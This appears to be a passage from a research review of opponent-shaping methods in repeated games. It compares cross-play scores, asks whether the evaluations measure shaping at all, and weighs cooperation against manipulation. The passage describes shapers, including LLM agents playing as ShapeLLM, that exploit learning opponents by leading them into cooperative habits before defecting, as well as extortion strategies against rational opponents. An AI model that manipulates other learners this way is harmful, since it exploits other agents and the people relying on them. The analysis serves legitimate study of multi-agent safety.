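where $p$ and $q$ are again the agent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. This is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1, so even perfect tit-for-tat doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. An agent that assumed the ordinary payoffs would expect this opponent to cooperate 72 per cent of the time.

Against an opponent that always defects, a tit-for-tat agent loses points only in the first round. A more forgiving agent that cooperates after 30 per cent of defections loses an average of 0.3 points a round throughout the game.

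### Opponents trained in another way

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* has some evidence on whether two capable shapers stop trying to exploit each other and cooperate instead. The researchers trained Shaper, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd against naive learners in IPD in the Matrix, a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, and then had them play each other without further training.

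| Pair | Scores per episode |
|---|---|
| Shaper and Shaper | 16.5 each |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 16.3 each |
| Good Shepherd and Good Shepherd | 0 each |
| Shaper and Good Shepherd | 28.6, 20.2 |
| Shaper and M-FOS | 7.3, 5.1 |
| M-FOS and Good Shepherd | 1.4, 1.9 |

Two naive learners that trained together earned about 5.6 each in this game, more than two Good Shepherds did. Shaper and M-FOS both do well with copies of themselves but earned little when they played each other. Equally sophisticated agents can therefore still do badly together. These agents had trained only against naive learners, and what they learned about influencing them didn't transfer reliably to other shapers.

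LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents train with copies of themselves. This makes them good partners for agents trained the same way, but it gives little evidence of how they would fare with an opponent that uses a different learning rule. The weak results against PPO in the negotiation game suggest some caution.

### Is this shaping at all?

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* defines shaping as acting to manipulate how the other player learns, and thereby how it later behaves. By this definition, the league evaluations of LOQA and Advantage Alignment don't measure shaping, because no player learns during them. Duque and colleagues write that they follow LOQA's protocol, in which a fixed policy plays against a range of other policies without any adaptation.

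Training doesn't show whether the agent can influence its opponent either. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so we can't separate the agent's influence on its opponent from its own learning. Advantage Alignment's settings for the Coin Game draw every opponent from the agent replay buffer, so each opponent is a frozen copy of the agent.

The LOQA paper concludes that LOQA agents can shape other LOQA agents. Its best evidence is the Coin Game run without self-play, where the agents still learned to reciprocate. But if both players in that run used LOQA, each had its own shaping term pushing it towards reciprocity, so each might have learned to reciprocate with little influence from the other.

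Cooperation between copies can also arise without any shaping term. Duque and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary Q-learners, trained in self-play and started with optimistic Q-values, learned a strategy called Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma. A Pavlov player repeats its last move if it went well and switches if it didn't, and two such players cooperate.

A cleaner test would be to freeze a trained agent, train a new naive learner against it, and check whether the learner becomes more cooperative than it does with other partners. Neither paper reports such a test. The closest result comes from the language-model study described in the previous section, in which a new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split.

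That result makes sense, because a frozen agent can steer a learner by being predictable. In the toy game, a naive learner facing tit-for-tat gains 1 point a round per unit of extra cooperation, so its own gradient moves it towards cooperating, but this may take a long time. If the learner adjusts its log-odds of cooperating by small exact gradient steps, going from 1 to 50 per cent cooperation takes about eight times as many steps as going from 50 to 90 per cent. A learner that has settled into defection may therefore look impossible to influence even though it is slowly moving towards cooperation.

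### Shapers that faced real learners

In Shaper's experiments, a naive learner updates its policy after every episode. Shaper updates its weights only after a series of episodes, called a trial, to increase its total reward over the trial. To test it, the researchers froze Shaper's weights and paired it with newly initialised learners. Shaper could still adapt through its memory, and the learners kept learning, so the test measures whether Shaper can steer their learning.

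Shaper depends on a recurrent network, which standard language models don't have. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replaced the recurrent memory with text. The prompt for ShapeLLM, their shaper, lists the last round's moves and how many times each outcome has occurred so far in the trial. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, and the opponent updates with PPO after each episode.

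ShapeLLM's scores come from 100 games that the shaper played after training against the opponent it had trained with. Neither was still learning, but the opponent had learned its policy alongside the shaper. The scores therefore don't show that a trained shaper could influence a new opponent in the same way.

| Game | Method | Two naive learners | Shaper, learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Shaper | −2.0, −2.0 | −0.1, −2.8 |
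| Matching pennies | Shaper | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| Coin Game | Shaper | 0.5, 0.3 | 4.6, −3.4 |
| IPD in the Matrix | Shaper | 5.6, 5.6 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | ShapeLLM | 1.0, 1.0 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | ShapeLLM | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | ShapeLLM | 1.3, 1.3 | 3.96, 3.96 |

(The scales differ between rows. The Coin Game and IPD in the Matrix scores are per episode and the others are per round.)

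With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, scores of −0.1 for Shaper and −2.8 for the learner mean that Shaper defected in about 90 per cent of rounds while the learner always cooperated. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. ShapeLLM's opponent likewise got 0.10, when mutual defection would have given it 1. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, a learner can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random.

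An opponent that had found its best response would not accept such results. These shapers exploit the learning process by leading the learner into a habit and profiting before it can correct that habit. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe three phases in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper first sharply cuts its initially high cooperation, then holds it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally lowers it almost to zero. Best Response Shaping gives its agent no incentive to learn this strategy, because the detective it trains against is meant to have already finished adapting.

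In Chicken, by contrast, two naive learners always end up with one swerving and the other going straight, and chance decides which. ShapeLLM goes straight early and often, which makes swerving the opponent's best reply, so the opponent learns to swerve. Shaping therefore only selects the equilibrium that gives ShapeLLM the higher reward.

Results against learners need a separate control because, in the Coin Game, an experienced agent can take every coin before a beginner reaches one, and the beginner then never learns. The Shaper paper therefore also reports how an already trained naive learner does against beginners. The trained learner scored 0.7 and its opponents −0.3, so competence alone doesn't account for Shaper's score of 4.6. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of past play and found that the extra information alone wasn't enough to shape an opponent.

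They also tried opponents that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. All three ended up scoring between 0.01 and 0.07 a round in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the researchers trained new shapers for each kind of opponent, so the result shows that the training method is robust, but not whether a single shaper could handle all three.

In IPD in the Matrix, players collect Cooperate and Defect coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Shaper picks up most of the coins early in a trial, especially the Defect ones. This leaves the learner with mainly Cooperate coins, and because it is rewarded for using them, it keeps collecting them later. Shaper isn't reciprocating, because it acts before the learner has done anything to reward or punish. Advantage Alignment's shaping term would not give an agent an incentive to do this, since it multiplies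 the opponent's advantage by a total over past steps, which is still zero at the start.

### Cooperation or manipulation?

Duque and colleagues expect Advantage Alignment to lead to more harmonious interactions among AI systems and between AI systems and people. The ethics statement in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* is more guarded, saying that shaping can be used for good or bad but arguing for more research because naive learners defect and shapers have tended to find better outcomes for both sides. Garcia Segura and colleagues emphasize the danger more, warning that a language model that keeps training on its interactions could be exploited by an opponent that has no access to its weights and knows nothing about it.

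Experiments with ShapeLLM show that the opponent's outcome depends heavily on the shaper's reward. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM exploited its opponent almost completely. When the shaper's payoffs were changed so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, the same algorithm led an opponent with unchanged payoffs to cooperate, and the opponent's average payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. The stag hunt needed no such change, because both players do best by hunting the stag together and the shaper gains nothing from exploitation.

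They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards, but then at equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. Summed rewards had the same weakness in the earlier games.

A selfish reward doesn't always lead to exploitation, though. In IPD in the Matrix, Shaper maximised only its own score, and the learner still earned almost as much. Against M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, the learner earned more than the shaper, about 24 points to 16, possibly because neither player can score until both have collected a coin, so a shaper needs the learner to stay active.

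LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents also maximise their own return, and nothing in the softmax model requires them to be fair. In the earlier LOQA calculation, an agent that always defected after a defection earned most by cooperating after only 72 per cent of the opponent's cooperations. The table shows how much return the opponent loses as a result, and also gives results for opponents that are more sensitive to their Q-values.

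| Opponent's $\beta$ | Agent cooperates after cooperation | Agent's average | Opponent's average | Each player's average if the agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | −1.24 | −1.74 | −1.28 |
| 5 | 77% | −0.87 | −1.51 | −1.01 |
| Always picks its best action | just over 52% | −0.52 | −1.96 | −1.00 |

At $\beta=1$, holding back some cooperation raises the agent's payoff by about 0.05 a round and lowers the opponent's by 0.45. Against a perfectly rational opponent, the agent gains almost half a point by cooperating just enough to make defection unattractive. The better an opponent is at following its own interests, the more the agent can take from it. Agents in Best Response Shaping also turned to extortion without the self-play term.

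The trained LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents don't appear to do this with copies of themselves. Unlike the opponent in the toy game, those copies retaliate. An agent trained mainly with weaker learners could behave quite differently.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting, so a long run of lower scores is a sign that an opponent is exploiting it. A learner that switched to constant defection at that point would have avoided the worst results in Shaper and ShapeLLM. It would still be open to extortion that keeps its score just above −2.
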